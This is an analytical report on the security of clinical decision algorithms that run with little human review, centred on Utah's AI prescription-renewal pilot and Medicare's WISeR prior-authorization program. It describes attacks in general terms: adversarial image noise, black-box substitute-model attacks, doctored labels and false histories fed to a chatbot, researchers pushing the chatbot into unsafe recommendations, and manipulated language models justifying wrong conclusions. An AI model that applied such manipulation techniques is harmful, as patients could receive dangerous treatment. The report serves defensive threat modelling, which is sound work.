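# Security of clinical decision algorithms that run with little human review

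## What these algorithms decide and how much of it a clinician checks

A clinical decision algorithm is software that makes or recommends a decision about a patient's diagnosis, treatment, triage or coverage. These algorithms range from a few lines of arithmetic inside a hospital's record system to, most recently, language models that converse with patients. For decades, nearly all of them advised a clinician, who then decided. Some now act on their own output, and a clinician reviews cases afterwards, reviews only a small share of them, or reviews them only when something prompts it.

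Doctors and regulators have debated this change mostly as a matter of ordinary safety, asking how often the software makes mistakes. Security is the narrower question of whether someone can make it fail on purpose. The answer depends heavily on whether, and at what stage, a person checks the software's output before it affects the patient.

### Four levels of checking

Under *review before action*, a clinician approves each decision before it takes effect. Under *retrospective review*, a clinician checks decisions after they have taken effect. Under *sampled review*, a clinician checks only a fraction of decisions, chosen at random or by rule. *Escalation* involves the least review, since a person reviews only the cases that the algorithm, the patient or a pharmacist refers.

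Few products fit one level exactly. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, is a risk score that the records company Epic supplies to hundreds of US hospitals. It uses a patient's chart to estimate the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. A nurse or doctor decides what to do about each alert, but nobody is alerted to scores below the threshold. An attacker who wanted a septic patient to go untreated would only have to keep the score below the threshold.

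Some image-reading algorithms run with even less human review. LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2018 under the name IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and no clinician interprets the photograph. Patients with a positive result are referred to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result go home for a year. Because only positive results are escalated, again no human examines a wrong "all clear".

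Automated insulin pumps adjust doses too often for anyone to approve each change. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses glucose sensor readings to adjust the insulin flow every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The patient's clinician reviews charts of the downloaded data at the next appointment, looking more at patterns than at individual doses. Between appointments, the pump's alarms go to the patient.

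The levels on this scale show when a clinician reviews a decision, but not how thoroughly. This matters for coverage decisions, which appear on paper to be the most closely checked. The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims whose diagnosis did not match the procedure, and a company doctor signed each denial before it went out. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that the doctors had signed denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each case over two months. Cigna disputed that portrayal.

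The fifth kind of decision is prescription renewal. A pilot in Utah is the most useful case because it is designed to move one algorithm along the scale in stages, and the state has published the contract.

### How a renewal works in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can try out a product, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 it signed a sandbox agreement with the state's licensing division and Doctronic, a company whose chatbot gives patients health information. Deseret News (2026) reported the announcement the following January. A patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190 and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

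The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement*, which carries signatures in spite of its title, includes Doctronic's own proposal as a schedule. The proposal lays out this path:

1. **Identity.** The patient opens an account and proves who they are through an outside verification company, to a federal standard for remote identity checks (NIST's "IAL2").
2. **Label.** The patient uploads a photograph of an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Image-recognition software extracts the drug, the dose and the name, and matches the name to the verified identity. If the match fails, the process stops and the patient gets a support address.
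3. **Pharmacy database.** The system queries Surescripts, a national network for electronic prescriptions, for anything more recent. A newer prescription with a different dose or schedule sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. **Questions.** The chatbot takes a history covering eight subjects, among them what the drug is for, whether it still works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, and whether the patient has had the blood tests that the drug calls for.
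5. **Decision.** The system applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates. Complexity, conflicting information and signs of a complication are all supposed to trigger escalation, and the patient may ask for a human at any point.
6. **Transmission.** An approved renewal, for 30, 60 or 90 days, goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label identifying it as the work of an AI system. The pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

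Two of these steps, the identity check and the Surescripts query, use information from sources other than the patient. The photograph and nearly all the answers come from the patient. An ordinary doctor's office also relies on the patient's word, but it usually has a chart as well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to get access to each patient's electronic health record. It weighed the benefits of access against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions. Jaiswal and three co-authors, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, were more concerned. They noted that nothing public showed that the system could access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and wrote that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

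The agreement bars controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of dose, which makes the service less useful to someone looking for opioids. These limits do less to prevent harm, because the drug list still includes apixaban, which prevents clots and can cause serious bleeding; flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat; and glipizide, which lowers blood sugar. The list seems designed to limit abuse more than injury.

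### Three phases, and what "250" counts

In Phase One, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal after it goes out. In Phase Three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. Escalation is available in every phase. The proposal also includes a language model that would check every patient interaction for problems, but this would not increase the share that clinicians review.

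Accounts of the pilot disagree about how many prescriptions physicians review at first. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic also reports 250 requests per group of medicines. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so if the count is per class, doctors would review more than 2,000 decisions before they took effect.

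The signed text specifies 250 patients in total. The proposal gives that figure twice, in its account of the workflow and under Phase One, and mentions no drug class either time. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, also presents the figure as a total. The Office's director can amend the proposal only in writing.

Reaching 250 does not by itself end Phase One, though. Officials told Utah's medical board that the system must first demonstrate consistent safety, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctronic's proposal lists the rates to measure, such as agreement between physician and algorithm, but sets no threshold for any of them. A later agreement with another company, Legion Health, requires agreement rates of over 98% on the first 250 requests and over 99% on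 the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the department.

### The dispute, and where the pilot stands

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately, in a request signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they rejected the premise that prescription renewal is clerical work. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgment about dose, side effects and interactions, and that a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

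The state refused the next day. It argued mainly that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. It added that it received monthly reports and could cancel the agreement at any time. This is a good defense of Phase One, but it gets weaker with each later phase, and those phases are the reason for having a pilot.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to support strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The physician Eric Bressman, in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), called the arrangement a flawed regulatory playbook. But Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing itself and wants it to meet standards like those for human doctors.

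The FDA has not intervened and has signaled that it does not plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen, which wants the program suspended, cites an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* arguing that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device" under federal law. That classification matters for security because makers of internet-connected medical devices must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities before they can sell the product. Without FDA involvement, Doctronic's most specific security duties are those in its contract with Utah.

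The available figures on the system's performance measure different things. Doctronic's proposal cites a 99.2% match with clinicians' treatment plans, but this comes from 500 urgent-care video visits, a different task from renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal 72% of the time and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes the disagreements more favorably, saying that reviewers agreed with the algorithm about as often as they agreed with each other and that the system erred toward caution. These accounts are compatible, but an agreement rate of 91% would still fall well short of the bar that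 the state set for Legion.

The most recent numbers come from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the data, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. The others may have gone to a physician, been refused or lapsed. The unknown split matters because only the requests sent to a physician were put in front of a human. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

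When Perrone wrote in July, physicians were still reviewing every order, but the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Legion also renews psychiatric medicines, and immediately escalates cases involving suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. In October the state added three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every acne case, but Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) notes that all three pilots could eventually run without human review. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed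 on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

### What there is to protect

Security engineers want a system to have three properties. *Confidentiality* means that only authorized people can read the data. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered data, software or decisions without authorization. *Availability* means that the system works when someone needs it. A stolen list of patients on antidepressants is a failure of confidentiality, and a dose changed without authorization is a failure of integrity. A renewal service that goes down over a holiday weekend, when patients are running out of heart medicine, is a failure of availability.

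Health care has understandably spent most of its security effort on confidentiality, because privacy law punishes leaks and leaks make the news. The cybersecurity clause in Utah's agreement with Doctronic has the same emphasis. It requires the company to take "reasonable protections against data leaks" and lists four measures under that heading, although one concerns availability (enough server capacity for continuous service) and another concerns integrity (mechanisms that verify software, firmware and information). The other two are separating test systems from live ones and tracking equipment and software over their working life.

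A typical integrity check detects changes to a file by computing a short fingerprint of it and comparing that with a stored one. This is useful for a program or a saved record, but it cannot show whether a photograph of a pill bottle was already false when the patient sent it.

### Who the attacker is and what they know

Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker. A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change.

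For a renewal service, one threat model might involve a patient who wants to keep taking a drug that no longer suits them. The patient knows what any user can see on the screen and can change the photograph and the answers. Because the patient's identity is genuine, identity verification is almost useless, and the service has to rely on the pharmacy database and the reviewing physician. A second threat model might involve an engineer at the vendor who has a grudge and may be able to edit the rules that the software applies to everyone. The main defenses are then fingerprinting the software and limiting who can change it, and the pharmacy database hardly helps. A security claim that leaves out the threat model could therefore hold against only one of these people.

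Research results on attacks depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. With full knowledge, which researchers call a white-box setting, the attacker has the model and its internal parameters, and can calculate which small change to an input will move the output furthest. With partial knowledge, the attacker may know the type of model, the source of its training data, or the score it gives with each answer. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. That can still be enough, because the attacker can train a substitute model on the answers they collect, use full knowledge of the substitute to design an attack, and try it on the real model, where it often works too.

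It is sensible for a defender to start by assuming that the attacker knows the system, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. Vendors keep their parameters private, but employees leave, some products rest on models that anyone can download, and public bodies publish documents. Utah's published agreement gives the order of the checks, the drug list, the broad triggers for escalation and the share of renewals that physicians will review. The state was right to publish it, since nobody could judge the pilot otherwise, but Doctronic's defenses therefore have to hold against people who have read it. Most attackers will realistically have only partial knowledge, and the identity check makes trial and error riskier for them than on an anonymous site because it ties each attempt to a verified person.

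### Why less checking changes the problem

An attacker might get the algorithm to approve a renewal it should have refused, such as a blood thinner for a patient who has begun to bleed. In Phase One, the approval is a recommendation that has no effect until a physician agrees. In Phase Two, it is a prescription, and the patient may collect the tablets before a physician opens the file, so the harm depends on how quickly the review follows. In Phase Three, a physician will most likely never open the file, and the patient may have up to 90 days' supply. The attack and the software are the same in all three phases, but in the last two the approval takes effect without a physician's agreement.

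The other problem is that a deception that works once on an algorithm will tend to work again, for anyone who learns of it, until somebody changes the software. Copies of an algorithm don't vary the way doctors do. If a patient deceives one doctor, the next may ask a different question or just have a bad feeling about it. The damage would be limited at Utah's present volume of a couple of thousand requests in nine months, but the company plans to expand to other states.

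The human check may not have been worth much. Clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, according to Doctronic's proposal. A physician who reviews a summary built from false answers will probably approve it too. Removing a poor check does little harm to ordinary accuracy, but it may weaken security more, because even a hurried physician is a second obstacle that the attacker cannot practice against, and can phone to check. How much more has to be determined empirically, and agreement rates between physicians and the algorithm do not measure it.

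Reviewing a few hundred cases gives a decent estimate of how often the software makes ordinary errors, such as misreading a blurred label, because these errors occur at a steady rate among the patients who happen to come along. It does not measure the risk of a deliberate attack, which has no natural rate. Doctored labels might be absent from the first thousand cases and then turn up in fifty on one afternoon, and the attacker will have chosen the kind of case where the system is weakest. A doctored label that the software reads perfectly can lead to the same wrong prescription renewal as a blurred label that it misreads. The misreading calls for better image recognition, whereas the doctored label calls for finding out who did it and where else they have tried.

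Utah's assessment of its Doctronic pilot shows how easily safety in ordinary use can be confused with security against attack. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that outside security researchers got Doctronic's chatbot to make unsafe recommendations. The state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, acknowledges a third-party report of potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The Office concluded that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That may well be correct, but typical users don't attack the system, so the finding leaves open what happens when someone does.

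## Working out who would attack and what they would gain

The quickest way to find the likely attackers of a clinical decision algorithm is to list its possible wrong answers and ask who would benefit from each. A clinic earns money when an operation is wrongly approved, an insurer saves money when one is wrongly refused, and a patient may want a prescription renewed when it shouldn't be. Other attackers want to steal the records the system uses or shut it down for ransom, and don't care what it decides.

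### Writing the entry for one attacker

Medicare, the US public insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, is a good example to work through because many of its rules are public. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Six technology companies, one in each of six states, now use AI to help judge whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. A clinic can ask for approval beforehand (prior authorization), or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

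Suppose a pain clinic in Texas wants approval for injections that its patients don't need. Its entry in the threat model could be as short as this:

- Goal: approval for injections that fall outside Medicare's criteria.
- Knowledge: the criteria and the list of required documents, which CMS publishes, plus the stated reasons for every earlier refusal.
- Access: the clinic writes the medical records that the company reads. It cannot touch the company's software.
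- Obstacles: the software, possibly a clinician, and later audits.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a detailed explanation with every refusal and lets a clinic resubmit as often as it likes. This is fair to an honest doctor who forgot to attach a scan, but it also lets a dishonest clinic edit the record until it passes. The safeguards in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* require a licensed clinician to confirm each refusal of a prior authorization request, but include no such rule for approvals. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) even counted it in favor of some procedures that software could approve them with less manual review. A fraudulent request may therefore reach a clinician only if the software does not approve it first.

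Providers can also become exempt from review for at least a year if they make at least ten requests and get 90% of them approved. During that time, the company may demand documents for no more than ten claims. An attacker could file ten honest requests and cheat once exempt. CMS vets exempt providers, and Medicare can take back money for unjustified claims. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports that exemptions were due to begin in Washington state in July, and that early data from Texas showed only 62% of requests approved at first, which means many clinics will not qualify soon. The exemption list still belongs in the threat model, because being on it is worth far more than any single approval.

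The other likely attackers start from very different positions:

| Attacker | Goal | Access at the start | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion group | A ransom | None, until it buys or steals a password | Copy the data, encrypt the systems, threaten to publish |
| Thief of medical records | Data to sell or to use in fraud | None, or a supplier's account | Copy records wherever someone has gathered them together |
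| Provider | Payment | Charts, images and billing codes | Alter or select what the algorithm reads |
| Insurer or its contractor | Fewer paid claims | The algorithm and its settings | Tilt it toward refusal, or leave such a tilt uncorrected |
| Patient | A drug | Their own answers and uploads | False history, doctored label |
| Drug or device company | A good trial result, more sales | Trial images, money to offer vendors | Alter the images, pay to shape recommendations |
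| Insider | Money or revenge | A working login, perhaps the right to edit rules | Change records or rules, sell access |
| State, or individual with a grudge | Disruption, or injury to one person | Anything from none to a shared home | Disable the system, change one patient's data or dose |

### Why billing and approval algorithms invite manipulation

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) gave an early account of the financial motive for attacking medical algorithms. What an insurer pays depends on the diagnosis codes a provider submits, and some providers "upcode", choosing whichever code pays most. Insurers spend millions on catching them and often demand a particular test as proof of the diagnosis. Finlayson and his co-authors thought it almost inevitable that insurers would one day demand confirmation from an algorithm,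 at which point anyone who could quietly influence its output could redirect billions of dollars. WISeR comes close to this prediction because it puts an algorithm between the provider and payment, but it checks a clinic's paperwork against coverage rules and does not make its own diagnosis.

One of the paper's examples involves a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer might respond to such cases by having an algorithm confirm from a photograph that each operation was necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then add noise to the photographs, too faint to see, that pushed the algorithm toward a diagnosis the insurer would cover. The paper's own attacks on three image classifiers worked well. Borderline photographs would be the safest to alter, because specialists already disagree about them and a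 human reviewer would find nothing odd.

An insurer could run the same fraud in reverse. If it had to cover eye surgery for every patient an algorithm diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, it could add noise to mildly positive photographs so that the algorithm read them as negative, and pay for fewer operations. A company testing a cancer drug could alter the scans that measure tumors. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval, so a favorable trial might bring in more money than false claims would over a lifetime.

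Much of the gaming may be legal, and a defender who looks only for hackers will miss nearly all of it. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) gives the example of an algorithm that refuses a claim coded as metabolic syndrome but pays when the doctor lists components of the syndrome, such as high blood pressure and high cholesterol, under separate codes. Both versions may be true, so a doctor who learns which one gets paid and sticks to it has arguably done nothing wrong. Recording high blood pressure after a single borderline reading is harder to defend, and inventing the reading is fraud. The article, as quoted by Harvard Law School, calls such influence "subtle, impactful, and sometimes ethically ambiguous".

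Attackers have a clear financial motive. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites estimates that fraud takes between 3% and 10% of US health spending, or between $100 billion and nearly $400 billion in 2019. These are rough guesses, and CMS concedes that fraud in traditional Medicare is hard to estimate directly. CMS also cites a study of Medicare claims which estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse had contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. As far as anyone knows, nearly all of this fraud involved people lying on ordinary forms.

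### Medicare pays its contractors for refusals

The companies that review WISeR requests have no need to fool an algorithm, since they run it. The threat from them is that they might set it to refuse too much, or notice that it refuses too much and leave it alone. CMS pays them for each refusal that stands, by this formula:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient has the procedure. The discount removes savings that Medicare's older reviews would have made anyway. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores for accuracy, timeliness and the like. (The American Hospital Association had expected a share of 10–20%, according to HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers, but the guide sets it at 25%.)

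Nerve stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 each in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. If that average is the benchmark and the discount is 3%, the figure CMS uses as an example, the company earns about $4,170 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. The worst possible quality score would cut the payment by about $417.

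That cut applies to every refusal in the quarter, but a company that issued just over 11% more refusals would earn all of it back, provided they stood. CMS has stronger measures than the multiplier. It audits decisions, can withhold payment and can expel a company from the program. It also pays nothing for a refusal that the company reverses on resubmission or that a patient or provider overturns on appeal, and the company pays to handle every resubmission.

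These are real deterrents, but several depend on somebody contesting the decision, so wrongful refusals that go unchallenged would still be profitable. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, patients and doctors appealed fewer than one in eight refusals in 2023, and insurers reversed most of the appealed refusals.

The evidence on the companies' behavior is mixed. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. It draws on about a thousand pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson) covers a later batch of letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. CMS told one that 459 cases were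 still waiting for a decision letter, and another that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Hanson notes that the letters do not prove that anyone lost necessary care. However, Washington hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two.

Backlogs and blank letters look more like signs of a rushed launch than of a scheme. But an outsider would have trouble telling the difference, because little is known about the AI systems the companies use, according to EFF. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, held that WISeR substantially affects the rights of providers and patients. A threat model for a program like this should therefore list the operator as a possible attacker, which an operator writing its own threat model is unlikely to do.

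### What extortion and stolen records are worth

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between US providers and insurers. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025) describes how a gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat broke into it in February 2024. The gang used stolen credentials to enter through a remote-access portal that reportedly didn't require a second proof of identity, then spread through the network and encrypted it. The attack severely disrupted billing and payment across the country for weeks.

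UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that he had approved a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin. The attackers had also taken data on about 190 million people, more than half the US population. Paying the ransom did not get the data back, and a second gang soon appeared with it and made its own demands. In an American Hospital Association survey that March, 74% of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care, including delayed authorizations.

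UnitedHealth estimated that the ransomware attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, roughly 140 times the ransom. Anyone who ranked threats by the attacker's potential gain would have badly underestimated this one. The gang also didn't need to know anything about medicine or machine learning, and it could have attacked a company whose main product was a decision algorithm in the same way.

US health organizations must report any breach that affects 500 or more people to the federal government. In 2024 they reported more than 700, affecting over 270 million people if someone caught in two breaches is counted twice. Change's breach accounted for roughly two-thirds of that total. The number of people affected fell in 2025, when no breach was nearly as large as Change's. Thieves often steal the data from systems outside the hospital. Amanna and Shinde describe the theft of 11 million patients'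 details from an external server that the hospital chain HCA used, and of an estimated 60 million records from many organizations through a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A vendor that copies charts for use by an algorithm creates another place where thieves can steal them.

These figures count records that people saw or took without permission, but not altered records or manipulated decisions. They are therefore good evidence about extortion and theft, but almost no evidence about the rest of the table.

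### Companies, insiders and people who mean harm

One drug company has already paid to change what a clinical decision algorithm recommends. Practice Fusion, which supplied record software to doctors' offices, admitted in 2020 that it had solicited nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of long-acting opioids. It paid $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases, including this one. According to the US Justice Department, Practice Fusion had let drug companies help choose the criteria that triggered its alerts. The alert followed simple rules, without machine learning. The vendor made the change itself, so nobody had to break in, and a fingerprint check on the software would have found nothing wrong.

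Language models could make this kind of influence harder to spot. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* names drug companies and health-care providers among those who might exploit the attacks it tests. It also warns that a manipulated model can write a plausible justification for a wrong conclusion.

Insiders need the least skill to attack. In 2020, a man who had lost his job at a Georgia medical supply company logged in through a fake account he had created earlier, edited more than 115,000 records and deleted over 2,000. This delayed shipments of protective equipment in the first weeks of the pandemic. He wanted revenge and made no money, so an estimate of financial gain would not have predicted the attack.

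An attacker may want to hurt a particular patient. Doctors switched off the wireless function of US Vice President Dick Cheney's heart implant in 2007 for fear that an assassin might use it. Few patients have enemies of that kind, and for most, a hostile relative who knows their phone password is probably a more realistic threat. States have mostly caused widespread damage rather than targeting individuals. The WannaCry worm, which the US and British governments attribute to North Korea, forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments in 2017, although it spread indiscriminately and hospitals do not seem to have been its specific target.

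A patient who lies to a service like Utah's, which renews no controlled substances, usually wants the drug for personal use and risks mainly their own health.

### Comparing a quiet fraud with a ransom

A rough calculation shows which of these numbers matter most. Every figure here is invented for illustration except the $17,200 average price and the $22 million ransom.

Suppose a clinic obtains 200 wrongful approvals a year for nerve stimulators and clears $5,000 on each after expenses, or $1 million in all. Altering the records costs it $100,000. The government pays $17,200 per approval, and if it catches the clinic, it can demand three times what it paid, the usual measure under the False Claims Act. That comes to $10.3 million. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $516,000 and the clinic can expect to make $384,000. With a 10% chance, the expected penalty is just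 over $1 million and the clinic can expect to lose $132,000. It breaks even at a little under 9%.

Suppose a gang spends $1 million on a break-in that has a one-in-five chance of earning a $22 million ransom. Its expected profit is $3.4 million, about nine times the clinic's. Most ransoms are far smaller than Change's, so this overstates what a typical gang would make. If the clinic belonged to a chain with 2,000 wrongful approvals a year, the chain's expected profit at a 5% risk would be about $3.8 million, slightly more than the gang's, and it could try again the next year. However, a fraud on that scale would be easier to notice.

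The result depends on the chance of detection. Nobody knows that number, and it is the one a defender can do most to change. The comparison also leaves out that the two attackers hardly compete. A gang abroad can't easily bill Medicare for nerve stimulators, and a pain clinic is unlikely to carry out a ransomware attack.

### Cheaper methods, and the shortage of known cases

A natural objection is that criminals have easier ways to make money than manipulating a model. A stolen password was enough to get into Change Healthcare, and a provider who wants to upcode can type a different code.

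The objection that attackers have easier methods than fooling an algorithm seems right for extortion groups and record thieves, and a hospital with a limited budget should fix its passwords before it worries about doctored scans. The objection is weaker for providers and patients, who already have access. They can rely on a false code only while nobody checks the claim. Once an algorithm checks it, getting past the algorithm becomes part of the fraud. This need not take technical skill, since writing a false sentence in a medical record is as easy as entering a false code.

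The lack of known cases is the stronger part of the objection. In 2019 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Amanna and Shinde, who work for Google Cloud and were proposing a security design that runs on it, reported in November 2025 that no large health-care data breach had been publicly traced to an exploit specific to generative AI. Their statement doesn't cover an attack that changes a decision without leaking data. In Utah, the people who pushed Doctronic's chatbot into unsafe recommendations were security researchers, and nobody has reported that it harmed a patient. The clearest documented case of someone corrupting a clinical decision algorithm for gain is still that of Practice Fusion, the vendor, which corrupted its own product.

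The lack of reported attacks is decent evidence against frequent, blatant ones. If attackers had repeatedly caused sudden, obvious harm, such as a ward full of patients getting the wrong insulin dose, somebody would probably have investigated and the story would have come out.

The absence of reported attacks is much weaker evidence against quiet attacks than against conspicuous ones. If each manipulated decision had a 1% chance of being recognized and made public, a hundred of them would still produce no reports about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). The chance of detection may be even lower for borderline scans or embellished charts. Breach-reporting rules don't help, because a clinic that uploads its own false record hasn't broken into any system. The absence of reports would mean more if hospitals and insurers kept the original inputs and routinely rechecked a random sample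 of decisions against them.

### Ranking the threats

An analyst can compare attackers by asking whether each could carry out the attack with the access they already have, how many decisions one success would change, how badly a patient could be hurt, whether anyone could undo it in time, and whether anybody would notice. This is more honest than ranking attackers by a made-up probability multiplied by a made-up estimate of harm, because so little is known about how often these attacks happen.

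For WISeR, providers rank first among potential attackers. They have access, a motive and a long record of fraud, and their requests may be approved without human review. The contractors rank second because they could affect every request in a state by changing one setting. Extortionists rank third. They would need to break in, but they could then stop all decisions at once, and gangs have shown that they will do this. Attackers targeting a particular patient rank near the bottom because the program covers mostly elective procedures and a wrongful refusal leaves time to object.

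For an automated insulin pump, the ranking of threats is almost reversed. No one gets paid for a wrong dose, so fraud hardly matters, but a single altered setting could kill someone overnight. For Utah's renewal service, the most common threat is probably patients giving false answers, which endangers one person at a time. An insider or intruder editing the approval rules is much less likely but would affect every patient at once. Rule tampering should therefore get the stricter controls, even though false answers will account for most logged incidents.

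The order also changes when payment rates change. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, amid reports of fraud from government inspectors. At an average of $21,200 per service, these were the most tempting approvals on WISeR's list. On January 1, 2026, the day WISeR began, CMS cut the rate for most of these products to about $127 per square centimeter, compared with a 2024 average of $1,470 according to KFF. A threat model written in December 2025 would have ranked skin substitutes first, but after the cut a false claim for one was worth less than a tenth as much.

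## Tracing where patient data can be altered before the algorithm reads it

An attacker who can't change a clinical decision algorithm may still be able to change the patient data it reads. Defenders who haven't mapped the path the data takes will probably protect the wrong part of it. A lung scan, for example, passes through the scanner's computer, the hospital network and an archive before software analyzes it, and a blood test result takes a similar path. Several people and programs can write to the data along the way, and each machine mostly accepts what it receives.

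### Drawing the path of one decision

Tracing is easiest when done backward from the order that affects the patient, such as a dose or a follow-up appointment. The analyst finds the output that triggered the order, identifies every piece of data behind that output, and follows each one back to the sensor, laboratory machine or person that produced it. At each stop, the analyst records who can write to the data, what proof of identity the system requires, and what it accepts without proof. The list of writers should include other programs, the manufacturer's support staff and anyone who can plug in a cable.

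Suppose a hospital has an algorithm read lung CT scans, sends the positives to a radiologist and sends everyone else home. Its map might look like this:

| Stop | Who can write | Usual proof of identity | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Clerks, referring doctors | Staff login | That the appointment is genuine |
| Scanner's workstation | Technician, manufacturer's support staff | A login, sometimes shared | The patient's details, the scanner's software |
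| Hospital network | Anyone with a device on the line | Often none | That the scan that arrives is the one that left |
| Image archive | Radiology staff, administrators, other machines | Passwords for people, often just a name and network address for machines | That a stored scan hasn't changed |
| Algorithm's server | Vendor, hospital IT staff | Login to the archive | Everything inside the file |
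| Result and order | The algorithm, clinicians | The algorithm's account | That the result belongs to this patient |

Readers often confuse the last two columns. A radiologist's password verifies who opened the archive, but not whether the scan was altered before it got there.

The number of scans an intruder can reach depends on which machine they break into. An intruder in the archive can reach every scan in the hospital, while one on a single radiologist's computer can reach only the scans opened there. Some of the machines most useful to an attacker are outside the clinical path. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical hospital layout in which the administrative assistant's computer has internet access for email and also connects to the imaging network to manage appointments. An attacker could therefore get from the internet to the scans with one convincing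 fake email.

### The formats that carry the data

Hospitals store and send scans in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). A DICOM file holds the image and labels such as the patient's name, the date and the scanner settings. Anyone who can write to an unprotected file can change the image or the labels.

The archive, called a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), collects scans from the machines that make them, stores them, and delivers them to radiologists and increasingly to algorithms. A single PACS product can take in data from many kinds of sources. The regulatory summary in Innolitics' *IntelePACS* lists CT, MR and ultrasound machines, X-ray devices, document scanners, imaging gateways and "other imaging sources".

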